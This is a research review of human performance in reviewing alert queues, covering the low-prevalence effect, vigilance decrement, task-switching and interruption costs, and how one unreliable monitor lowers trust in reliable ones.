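Field evidence has a different weakness. According to the same review, most users pay less attention to warnings about insecure website connections if they see them frequently. But people have probably ignored a frequent warning many times without harm, so they experience repetition and low validity together.

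The chemical-plant experiments happen to separate the effect of repetition from that of unreliability, because the group with the most reliable alarms also received the most alarms, about 72 per 100 containers compared with about 42 in the group with a PPV of 0.1. When students could not check the alarms, the group with the most reliable alarms responded far more, although it should have responded less if repetition were what mattered. The sessions were short, though, and the students had to make a decision about every container, so they almost certainly noticed the light.

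### Rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists search for things that are almost never there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that rarity itself makes such searches much less accurate. When they cut the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to a later summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Rich, Kunar and colleagues, in *Exploring the boundaries of the low prevalence effect*, found this low-prevalence effect even in a task as easy as spotting a horizontal line among vertical ones.

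People could miss more targets because their sensitivity has fallen or because their criterion has become stricter, meaning that they demand more evidence before saying "target". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out which. Rare targets made the criterion stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The average change in sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations, and the true change could easily be zero. Professionals (radiologists and airport security officers) did not differ reliably from novices.

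The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, which often happens when unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the experiments set the prevalence at 2% to 5%, and very few went below 1%.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that people searching for rare targets also answer "absent" sooner. A reviewer may therefore miss a rare problem because she saw it and judged the evidence too weak, or because she stopped looking before she reached it.

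A stricter criterion is not necessarily a mistake, because it can reduce total errors when real problems are rare. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 examines 1,000 flags, of which 20 are real. If she uses the criterion that would be best when half of the flags are real, she misses about 3 real problems and wrongly reports about 155 harmless events. If she uses the criterion that minimizes total errors, she wrongly reports only about 2 harmless events but misses about 17 of the 20 real problems. Her total errors fall from about 159 to 18. But if a miss is 49 times as harmful as a wrong report, the first criterion is best, because the greater harm of a miss exactly offsets the rarity of real problems.

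The low-prevalence effect does harm when people adjust to rarity without fully considering the consequences of a miss. They do partly consider the stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation does too.

In a queue of flags, the share of items that are real problems is the positive predictive value (PPV). A low PPV can therefore lead to two different failures. A reviewer who has learned that most flags are false may not open the next one, while a reviewer affected by the rarity of real problems opens it, looks at the evidence and wrongly closes it.

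Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also studies physical security. Its *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021) reports that analysts develop a "no threat" bias when false alarms are common, which fits both explanations. It also notes the opposite problem: if analysts saw alarms only for actual attacks, they might never see one. The finding is tentative because Sandia acknowledges shortcomings in its second experiment and presents the work mainly as a platform for further studies.

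### Feedback and wandering attention

People sometimes become less strict when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people to judge whether dots on a colour scale from purple to blue were blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end, but that share then dropped to 10% without warning. When participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, they called fewer ambiguous dots blue once blue became rare. Without that feedback, they called more of them blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed largely the same with or without feedback.

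Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more and more often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false alarms and become more cautious. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had done the feedback condition first kept their strict criterion after the feedback stopped.

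Some reviewers get much more feedback than others. A nurse who walks to the bedside usually finds out at once whether the alarm was real, while a security analyst who passes a case to another team may never hear how it ended. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards a stricter criterion was considerably larger in experiments that gave feedback after every answer. Those experiments may therefore overstate the low-prevalence effect for jobs where reviewers seldom learn the outcome.

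Some of the misses may come from boredom instead of a change in criterion. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls over 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the minds of those searching for rare targets appeared to wander more. In most of the analyses, the target's rarity added little to the prediction of accuracy once the researchers accounted for attention.

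Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the whole cause. The statistical models that left out rarity outperformed the others, but usually by small margins, and one analysis of the same data still found a direct effect of rarity. The measure of mind wandering also relied on self-reports. But if attention accounts for even part of the effect, reviewers who are told to be less strict will still miss some problems because their minds wander.

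Most of this research also uses separate displays and requires an answer for each, which is more like reviewing a queue of flags than watching a live monitor and responding only when something appears. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that when people watched continuously, changing how often targets appeared did not change the number of false alarms. The paper suggests that people make less use of the odds that a particular display contains a target when they never have to answer "yes" or "no" about it.

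### Detection over a long watch

People who watch for infrequent signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, tested for it in a simulated security task at a US Air Force laboratory. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers watched columns of internet addresses and port numbers. They had to press a key within three seconds whenever a new entry at the top exactly matched one already in its column. The display updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match. Six people worked under each combination, and they detected the following percentages of matches:

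| Updates per minute | Share with a match | Minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |

Across all four groups, detection held at about 80% for half an hour and then fell to 69%. Overall, the faster display lowered detection from 89% to 66%, a larger drop than the one over time. Rare matches were also harder to catch, but nearly all of that difference came from the faster display.

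Sawyer and colleagues attribute the late drop to the exhaustion of limited mental resources, which motivated volunteers may have held off for the first 30 minutes. However, the group with the fast display and frequent matches showed no decline, even though it examined as many updates as the other fast group and had more matches to respond to. If effort alone caused the drop, that group should have declined at least as much. This is only a hint, because each group had just six people and the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the groups' trends.

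The experiment also cannot show whether sensitivity or criterion changed, because false alarms were too few to analyse.

Sawyer and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit rarity by flooding a network with harmless traffic that triggers the detectors. Analysts would then have more items to examine, and a smaller share of them would be real. Judging by the figures for the faster display, this could do considerable damage.

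Fatigue within a session differs from alarm fatigue built up over months. It may explain why a reviewer misses a problem at the end of a long shift, but not why she ignores a familiar alarm in the first minute of one.

### Which explanations can be separated?

Overload is the easiest cause to isolate, because a researcher can add other work and leave the alarms alone, as Manzey and colleagues did with the third task in the chemical plant. The busy students did check less, but it is unclear whether they were too stretched to check or had sensibly decided to spend their time elsewhere. The clinic records are a poorer test of overload, since the number of visits in a year is a weak measure of how rushed any one visit was.

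Learned low validity also has good experimental support. When the students could not inspect the containers, the light was their only evidence, so a stricter standard of evidence could not explain why they ignored it. When people can examine each item, the effects of low validity and rarity are hard to separate unless researchers record both whether a reviewer opened a flag and what she concluded.

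Habituation is the least certain explanation for people's failure to act. Repetition clearly reduces attention and brain activity, but none of the evidence here shows that people stopped acting on an alarm that remained frequent and accurate. An experiment could settle this by giving some reviewers frequent alarms and others occasional ones, with mostly true alarms for half of each group and mostly false alarms for the other half, and following everyone for several weeks. If response also fell among reviewers whose frequent alarms were nearly always true, and their other work had not increased, habituation would be the likely cause.

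## What does switching between kinds of alert cost?

Reviewers usually handle more than one kind of flag in a day. A security analyst may go from a suspicious login to a possible virus and then to an unusually large download, each of which needs different evidence and rules. People are slower, and usually less accurate, on an item that follows one of a different kind. Psychologists call this extra time or error the switch cost. In simple laboratory tasks, the delay is a fraction of a second, which would hardly matter to someone who spends minutes on each flag. But people who return to a half-finished job on a computer can take half a minute to resume work.

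These figures come from three situations, each of which hurts a reviewer's performance in its own way. She may finish one flag and then open another of a different kind, an alarm may pull her away from a half-checked flag, or she may have to look for several kinds of problem in a single image or record.

### The task-switching experiment

*Control and Interference in Task Switching*, a review by Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues, traces the method to 1927, when the psychologist Jersild gave people lists of numbers. On some lists they did the same calculation throughout, such as adding 6 to every number, and on others they alternated between adding 6 and subtracting 3. People generally take longer on mixed lists, but the comparison cannot show why, because a mixed list requires them both to switch tasks and to keep two rules in mind instead of one.

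Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, separated the cost of switching from the cost of keeping two tasks in mind by having people do each task twice before changing. Participants saw a letter-digit pair, such as "G4", that moved clockwise around a two-by-two grid. In the top squares they judged whether the digit was odd or even, and in the bottom squares whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. They had to keep both rules in mind throughout, so any difference between the first and second trial of a task came from the switch.

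People were slower on the first trial after each change of task, even though the order never varied and the position on the screen showed which task was due. The slowdown shrank as the pause before the next pair grew to 0.6 seconds, but much of it remained even after 1.2 seconds. In a final experiment, the task changed every four trials, and only the first of the four was slow. In most queues the changes come at random, and Kiesel and colleagues report that people facing random changes usually keep speeding up over several repeats of the same task.

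LaPlume, Reimers and Wiseheart (2022), in *Component processes in task switching*, measured how much time each part of a task switch adds. They tested 12,533 people, most of whom found the test through a link on the BBC's science website. Participants judged either the sex or the emotion of a face, depending on a cue word. The cue was "gender" or "sex" for one task and "emotion" or "feeling" for the other. Using two words for each task let the researchers separate the time people need to take in a new instruction from the time they need to change task.

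| Trial | Average response | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Only one task in the block, same cue word | 534 ms | |
| Two tasks in the block, same task and same cue word as before | 753 ms | 219 ms |
| Two tasks in the block, same task but a new cue word | 927 ms | 174 ms |
| Two tasks in the block, new task and new cue word | 1,110 ms | 183 ms |

When a block contained both tasks, people were 219 ms slower than in single-task blocks, even if neither the task nor the cue had changed. This slowing, known as the mixing cost, probably reflects the effort of keeping both tasks ready. It was larger than the 183 ms that changing tasks added. A reviewer with a mixed queue may therefore lose time even on flags of the same kind as the one before, and counting only the switches would leave that time out.

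The experiment probably exaggerates how much switching impairs experienced staff. Participants had little practice, and the researchers chose the faces and keys so that the two tasks always required different answers to the same face. On the other hand, the researchers dropped more than half of the 29,242 completed sessions, mostly because of high error rates, so the averages leave out many of the people who found the test hardest.

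These millisecond delays don't translate directly to reviews that last minutes. In a mixed block, changing both the task and the cue added 357 ms, or 47%, to the time for an exact repeat. A flag that normally takes one minute to review would take 60.4 seconds after a change if the delay is fixed, or 88 seconds if it grows in proportion to the length of the task. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either assumption, because all its tasks took about a second. Reviewing a flag also involves steps that judging a face does not, such as opening another program or remembering how a particular hospital ward or computer network normally behaves.

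### Why preparation does not remove the cost

A queue could show reviewers what kind of flag comes next, and they would probably use that to prepare. The laboratory results suggest that this would remove only part of the switching cost, and psychologists disagree about what causes the rest.

Rogers and Monsell proposed that people can complete part of the mental changeover in advance but can't finish it until the new item appears. Monsell's later review, *Task switching* (2003), also cites carry-over, in which the previous task stays partly active and interferes with the new one. De Jong, as described by Kiesel and colleagues, argued instead that people sometimes prepare fully and sometimes not at all, which looks like partial preparation only when trials are averaged. If so, stronger motivation should make full preparation more common, but paying participants for speed in a follow-up experiment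 barely raised the share of fully prepared trials.

An experiment by Lien and colleagues, also covered in the review, is closer to a reviewer's situation because each task had several rules. Participants switched between judging an object's colour and its shape, with three possible answers for each. When they had more than two seconds to prepare, they showed no switch cost for one favoured rule in each task but still showed large switch costs for the other two. They seem to have prepared only one rule for each task. Similarly, an analyst who knows that a login alert is next may have only the most familiar explanation ready.

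Kiesel and colleagues report robust switch costs even in experiments where people chose which task to do on every trial. Yamaguchi and Swainson (2025), in *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?*, studied trials on which people saw a cue but had no task to perform. They conclude that working out which task a cue calls for may be enough to slow the next task, although responding might produce a more lasting cost. A reviewer who opens a flag, sees what kind it is and puts it back could therefore lose a little time on the next flag as well as on the one she put back.

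### Interruptions in the middle of a check

A nurse who leaves a half-finished task to answer an alarm has to remember where she left off. The time between her return and her next step is called the resumption lag. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton measured an average lag of 3.8 seconds in a complex computer task, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions. The extra two seconds are a small loss, but interruptions also cause mistakes.

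Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested 300 students on a procedure with seven steps, one for each letter of the word "unravel". At U they judged whether a character was underlined or in italics, at N whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet, at R whether a character was red or yellow, and so on through L, then started again. The students could already spell the word, so they didn't have to learn the order. About every six steps, the screen changed and they had to type a few characters before continuing.

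Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students did the wrong step next, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. These errors rose only on the first step after an interruption. Students lost their place in the procedure but judged colours and letters within each step as well as before. The researchers told students who scored above 90% to go faster, so the test probably produced more errors than careful work would. But a short interruption could also make an analyst lose her place in a list of checks. She might skip the sign-in records, carry out every other check correctly and close the flag without noticing that she had missed one.

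In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) report three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. The resumption lag, the time people took to resume the original task, was longer after longer and more demanding interruptions. Monk et al. attribute this to memory of the original goal fading, which people can slow by rehearsing the goal if the interrupting task leaves them enough capacity.

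Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, interrupted people who were solving simple Tower of London problems, puzzles that require planning several moves ahead. Participants resumed faster if they had a brief chance to prepare before the interruption. The benefit depended partly on what they saw when they returned, and changes to the visual cues on the screen made it harder to recall the goal. A monitoring screen that refreshes while the analyst is away may therefore remove the details that would have reminded her what she was doing.

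When people return to an interrupted decision, they may also recall only part of the evidence they had already gathered. The results of *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* are consistent with this. According to the paper, studies of interruption have produced mixed results, though most find some harm.

*Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2010) provides the best-known evidence from hospitals. Researchers watched 98 nurses prepare and give 4,271 medicines in two Sydney hospitals. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures and 13% more clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. The researchers did not assign interruptions at random, so part of the association could arise because complicated cases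 attract both interruptions and errors. The interruptions also came from many sources besides alarms.

For *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Shakeri Hossein Abad, Noaeen and colleagues (2018) surveyed 141 software developers, and 81% considered task switching a type of interruption. Nearly all said they needed extra time to regain focus after a disruptive interruption, but only 46% thought they made more errors. People may notice the delay more easily than the mistakes, since someone who knew they had skipped a step would go back and do it.

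These studies probably overstate the cost for a reviewer who finishes each flag before opening the next, because she has no place to remember and no half-gathered evidence to recover. *The Hidden Cost of Window Management* (Jeuris, Tell and colleagues, 2018) cites research suggesting that interruptions cause fewer errors when they fall between tasks. However, many flags cannot be finished in one sitting. An analyst who has asked a colleague about a strange login must set the flag aside until the colleague replies. The paper also cites findings that an unfinished task can impair performance on the next one, but that making a specific plan for the unfinished task can eliminate this effect.

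### Looking for several things at once

Airport screeners look for guns, knives and explosives in the same image rather than finishing one task and beginning another, so the switch cost is a poor guide to the difficulty of their work. Menneer and colleagues (2007), in *Costs in Searching for Two Targets*, found that people were less accurate when they searched for two kinds of threat at once than when they searched for each separately. One likely reason is that a person looking for a single kind of object can direct her attention by its typical colour or shape, whereas two dissimilar objects share no such feature.

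Separate searches require somebody to look at every bag twice. The added accuracy may be worth the extra work at an airport, but that work would be harder to justify for a queue in which nearly every item is harmless.

A monitoring flag usually reduces this difficulty by naming the suspected problem. An analyst who opens a malware alert knows what to look for, even if the previous alert concerned a login. The difficulty returns if she must also notice anything else wrong with the machine, or if the monitor gives only a general score for suspicious behaviour. Sorting such flags by the monitor that raised them would not help, because she would still have to look for several things in each one.

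### A mixed queue and a sorted one

Suppose a reviewer has 120 flags waiting, each equally likely to come from any of four monitors. In random order, each flag after the first has a three-in-four chance of differing in type from the one before, so the expected number of changes is 119 × 3/4, or about 89. Sorting the flags by type reduces that to three. If each change takes 10 seconds, switching takes about 15 minutes in the random queue and half a minute in the sorted one.

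Random order produces fewer changes when one type dominates. For n flags, the expected number is

(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the squared shares of each type).

If one monitor raises 85% of the flags and the other three raise 5% each, the 120 flags give about 32 changes instead of 89. A site with one very noisy monitor therefore has less to gain from sorting than a site with the same number of monitors that flag equally often. Flags that arrive in bursts from the same monitor also produce fewer changes.

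The assumed 10 seconds matters even more. Jeuris and colleagues timed people switching between realistic computer jobs: typing up a document, searching the web, comparing two texts and organising pictures. Each job needed two to four windows. The analysis covered 44 returns to an earlier job by six people. On average, they took 8.9 seconds to leave the old job, partly because the researchers let them finish what they were doing, and another 25.5 seconds to start the next. In 31 of the 44 switches, participants began by working out which files they needed, usually by reopening the instructions. They made at least one error, such as opening the wrong window, in half of the switches.

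Most of that time went on finding and arranging windows. Bringing one open window to the front took 3.5 seconds on average, so 10 seconds is plausible for a reviewer who needs two or three windows for each kind of flag. It is probably too long if all four monitors share a single screen. The estimated total for the 120 flags varies enormously with the figure chosen:

| Time per change | Basis | Random order | Sorted by type |
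|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 s | New task and cue in the face experiment | 32 seconds | 1 second |
| 3.5 s | Bringing up one open window | 5 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 10 s | Assumption | 15 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 25.5 s | Starting again on a job with several windows | 38 minutes | 77 seconds |

At one minute per flag, the reviews take two hours, so switching could add between less than 1% and about 30% to that time. If the increase is near 30%, software that opens the right windows automatically might remove much of it without changing the order of the flags.

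Sorting also changes how long each type of flag waits. The reviewer doesn't start on the last type until the other 90 flags are done, which takes 90 minutes. The average wait is slightly shorter in the sorted queue, about 60 minutes compared with 67, because the reviewer spends less time switching. But flags of the last type wait 105 minutes on average, compared with about 15 for the first type.

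Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, provide a way to weigh such delays against the cost of switching. They designed their method for email notifications, but it applies to any message that might be urgent. For each message, a program estimates the probability that it belongs to each of several classes of urgency, and each class has a rate at which losses build up while the message waits. The expected loss per minute of delay is

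sum over classes of (probability of the class × loss per minute in that class).

The program should interrupt the user when the loss that an immediate alert would avoid is greater than the cost of the interruption.

Sorting the 120 flags by type would be a mistake if it delayed urgent problems too long. Suppose that 2% of the flags in the last type are real problems, and that only those problems get worse with time. On average, 0.6 of the 30 flags are real, and each waits 38 minutes longer than it would in random order. Sorting therefore adds an average of about 23 minutes of delay to real problems and saves the reviewer about 14 minutes. It does more harm than good if a minute of delay to a real problem is worse than the loss of about 40 seconds of her time, as it would be for a patient who has stopped breathing. Reviewing that type first would avoid the conflict, but only if the queue is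 complete at the start. An urgent flag that arrives ten minutes later would still have to wait or interrupt the review of another type.

None of the experiments described here gave reviewers the same flags in mixed and grouped order, so the calculation remains an estimate. Grouping flags by type should save time, especially where each type needs its own software and background knowledge, but the evidence for how much time it saves is weaker. The effect on reviewers' decisions is much less certain than the effect on time, because the clearest increases in error come from studies that interrupted people during a task, and switching types between completed flags doesn't do that.

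A trial at a real security centre could also overestimate the benefit of sorting alerts by kind. An analyst who sees 30 similar alerts in a row may notice that 12 of them come from the same faulty sensor and close them together. That would save a lot of time, but not because she switched less often. To measure the effect of switching alone, researchers would need to use alerts that are unrelated to one another and give both groups the same tools and the same mixture of real and false alerts.

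### Variety and monotony

Reviewing thirty flags of one kind in a row may be quick, but it is monotonous. Experiments by Adler and Benbunan-Fich, which Jeuris and colleagues summarise, suggest that some switching can help. Productivity was highest with a moderate amount of switching. Switching improved performance on easy tasks, apparently because the variety was stimulating, but could reduce it on hard tasks as the mental load became too great.

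Accuracy did not improve along with productivity, and it fell considerably at high levels of switching. This is a serious drawback in monitoring, where a reviewer who closes more flags but misses more real problems has not improved. The cause of the drop is also uncertain when participants choose when to switch. People often change tasks out of frustration or exhaustion, so those who switched most may have been struggling already.

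The tasks in this research were puzzles such as sudoku, and participants could switch between them by pressing a button. Flags that take a few seconds and appear on the same screen are most like these puzzles, so mixing them might relieve boredom and do little harm. Switching away from a complicated investigation that needs its own tools could do more harm, and such an investigation is probably varied enough already.

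## Does one unreliable alarm lower trust in the others?

An analyst may receive flags from a virus scanner that is usually right and a login monitor that is usually wrong. In most laboratory experiments on this kind of situation, people who work with one unreliable system also lose some trust in the reliable ones beside it, even when those make no mistakes. The spillover is often partial, though, and a few experiments found none.

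### Two theories of trust

Under component-specific trust, a reviewer judges each monitor on its own record. If the login monitor raises ten false alarms in a row, she doubts only the login monitor. Under system-wide trust, she forms one impression of all her monitors and applies it to every flag, so the same false alarms also make her doubt the virus scanner. The scanner's good record should also make her trust the login monitor more than it deserves, although most of the research is about how people lose trust in the reliable monitor.

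Many results fall between the two theories. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) classifies any loss of trust that spreads to a reliable component as system-wide trust. This groups someone who trusts the scanner slightly less with someone who cannot tell the scanner from the login monitor.

### The cost of a pooled impression

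Suppose monitor A is right 90% of the time and raises 10 of every 100 flags, while monitor B is right 10% of the time and raises the other 90. Each monitor finds nine real problems, so the positive predictive value (PPV) of the whole queue is 18%. This is much closer to B's PPV than to A's because B raises most of the flags. A reviewer who judges every flag by the pooled PPV will think A's flags are one-fifth as likely to be real as they are, and B's almost twice as likely.

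Whether this does any harm depends on the cost of a check. As before, a flag is worth checking when its PPV exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 100 and a check always reveals a real problem, the 100 flags lead to these total losses:

| Cost of a check | Judging each monitor separately | Judging by the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Checks everything: 500 | Checks everything: 500 |
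| 15 | Checks only A's flags: 1,050 | Checks everything: 1,500 |
| 25 | Checks only A's flags: 1,150 | Ignores everything: 1,800 |

When a check costs little, pooling the two alarms makes no difference. When a check costs 15, a reviewer who pools them wastes time on B's flags, and when it costs 25, she misses nine real problems that A flagged. If she had received only A's flags, she would have checked them all and caught those nine. At a cost of 25, adding B would therefore double the number of real problems flagged but reduce the number she catches from nine to zero.

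Pooling also hurts reviewers who match their response rate to the PPV, as most of Bliss's students did. A reviewer who matches each monitor's PPV separately answers nine of A's flags and nine of B's, and catches nine real problems on average. A reviewer who matches the pooled PPV also answers 18 flags, but spreads her responses evenly over the queue and catches about three.

### The gauge experiments

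*Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) tested the two theories with 36 people who watched two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying an unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had an automated aid to help detect failures, and participants could agree with the aid or ignore it. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to a later summary in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). Reliability here is the share of an aid's judgements that are correct, counting silences as well as alarms, so it differs from the PPV. Participants appeared to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability instead of judging each aid separately.

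With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system, so Rice and Geels used four gauges in a 2010 experiment, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the tracking task and made the imperfect aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms, but the spillover remained. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight, with one aid that was either perfect or 70% reliable. Rice and colleagues report that people still grouped the aids together.

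These experiments give better evidence that distrust spreads than of how far it spreads. If people simply averaged the aids, the spillover should shrink quickly as the number of good aids grows:

| Aids | Average reliability | Drop for a perfect aid judged by the average |
|---|---|---|
| One at 100%, one at 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| Three at 100%, one at 70% | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| Seven at 100%, one at 70% | 96.25% | 3.75 points |

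A reviewer who averaged eight aids in this way would have little reason to change how she treats the good ones. A large spillover in that experiment would therefore suggest something other than averaging, such as a general suspicion of automation after seeing it fail. In a mixed queue, a faulty monitor that rarely raises a flag does little damage if people average, but it could do a lot if a few memorable failures are enough to make them suspicious.

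Rice took part in all three gauge experiments, so results from other researchers are especially useful. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four simulated drones that classified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received performance information, they rated the other drones as less trustworthy, even though those were always correct. They also checked the drones' classifications more often, spent longer on the checks and made less accurate decisions. The extra checking suggests that the loss of trust affected participants' behavior as well as their ratings, but some of it was probably sensible because one drone did need checking.

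### False alarms and misses

False alarms from one unreliable aid appear to lower trust in the others more than misses do. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), one of eight aids was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The faulty aid raised false alarms for some participants and missed failures for others. Both kinds of error reduced dependence on the perfect aids, but false alarms had a greater effect, both on compliance with the aids' warnings and on reliance on the aids when they gave no warning.

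A false alarm may be easier to notice than a miss. It draws attention to the aid just when the aid is wrong, while a person discovers a miss only by looking at the gauge or learning the outcome later. The difference could be larger in a security centre than in the laboratory, because people may never find out about a missed attack.

The result means that a low alarm threshold does more harm than is apparent from one monitor's figures. A designer who lowers monitor B's threshold to catch a few more problems may also weaken the response to A, and may lead reviewers to start checking for problems that A would have caught. The evidence for this difference is thin, however. Tunstall and colleagues used the same eight-gauge design as Geels-Blair and colleagues. The two papers share two authors and may well report the same experiment, so counting them as two independent findings would be unwise.

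### When spillover is reasonable

Losing trust in a second device is sometimes reasonable. If two monitors use the same sensor or the same maintenance crew, a failure in one is evidence about the other. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all its subsystems work. If one subsystem becomes unreliable, the operator perhaps ought to stop using all of them.

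Rice and colleagues asked 94 people in the United States to imagine a four-hour flight. One group read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake because their automation had failed, and the other read about an uneventful flight. Both groups then rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screen. In a second survey, 120 other people imagined a long drive in a rental car, with or without a faulty low-fuel light, and rated their trust in the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. In both surveys, people who read about a failure reported lower trust.

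Those comparisons average over all five devices, including the one that failed, so they do not isolate the spillover to the others. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* used a similar oxygen-mask story and gives more direct evidence. Trust in most of the other devices was lower by nearly as much as trust in the masks. But these passengers had no record of how the autopilot or the landing gear had performed, whereas participants in the gauge experiments could watch the good aids perform perfectly. Without such a record, a passenger may reasonably suspect that an airline with faulty masks also neglects its other equipment.

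Rice and colleagues also tried to find out who is most prone to spillover. In the flight survey, they considered a dozen characteristics, including age, education and fear of flying. Only negative feelings about automation failures predicted how much trust people lost in the devices that still worked. Those feelings accounted for about a fifth of the variation, and the rental-car survey gave much the same result.

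Even when monitors are independent, the pool is a sensible starting point for one with a short record. A reviewer might treat the pooled 18% as if it were worth ten flags of experience with monitor A:

estimated PPV of A = (10 × 0.18 + A's real flags so far) / (10 + A's flags so far).

The reviewer's estimate of the share of A's flags that are real starts at 18%. It rises to 54% after ten of A's flags, nine of them real, and to 83% after 100 flags, 90 of them real. On this account, spillover is reasonable for a new reviewer but should fade with experience, so a reviewer who still judges A by the pool after a year is making an error.

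### Experiments without the usual spillover

The earliest studies found that people trusted each part of a system separately. Lopez and colleagues describe two experiments by Lee and Moray, published in 1992 and 1994, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem occasionally failed, and trust in it could change without affecting trust in the other two.

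*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on a simulated industrial process in which distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same system. Whether a reviewer's distrust spreads may therefore depend largely on what she regards as a component. If a single program raises both login and malware alerts, she may treat them as two functions of one component and distrust both after a series of unreliable login alerts.

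The two studies by Lee and Moray lasted several sessions over more than one day. According to Lopez and colleagues, only one other study of this kind did so, and all three found that people trusted each component separately. Most of the experiments that found spillover lasted about an hour, which fits the idea that people first judge the components as a group and learn to tell them apart with experience. The spillover experiments also tended to add time pressure or a demanding second task, so workload could also explain the difference, since busy people may be less able to keep track of each component's reliability.

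An unreliable companion can even make a reliable system look better. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), people searched a simulated building with two teammates. They adjusted their trust in each teammate to that teammate's actual reliability, but the other teammate's performance still biased their trust. The size and direction of the bias depended on whether the teammates were two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar ones. Neither theory of trust predicts that the direction would change, because a shared impression can only pull the good teammate's rating down towards the bad one's.

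### Keeping the records apart

Reviewers could learn each monitor's track record more easily if they knew which monitor raised each flag and found out whether the flag was real. It may also help if the monitors look or sound different from one another. Some alerts in air traffic control share a sound, so the listener can't tell which one went off until she looks at the screen.

Feedback helps, but it does not remove the spillover. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), people watched four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often people agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. Walliser and colleagues also gave participants performance information. Lopez and colleagues note that this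 stopped participants from trusting all four drones equally, although the faulty drone still lowered trust in the others.

Making the systems look different did not prevent system-wide trust in the one experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe. Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave half of their participants four similar drones and the other half four that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and both groups showed the effect. The second group may have noticed the differences but still thought of all four as drones.

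Lopez and colleagues tried voices instead. They had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different named assistant, with its own voice, for each room. The automation worked perfectly for 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time while the other rooms stayed perfect. The students rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100 after each stage:

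| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

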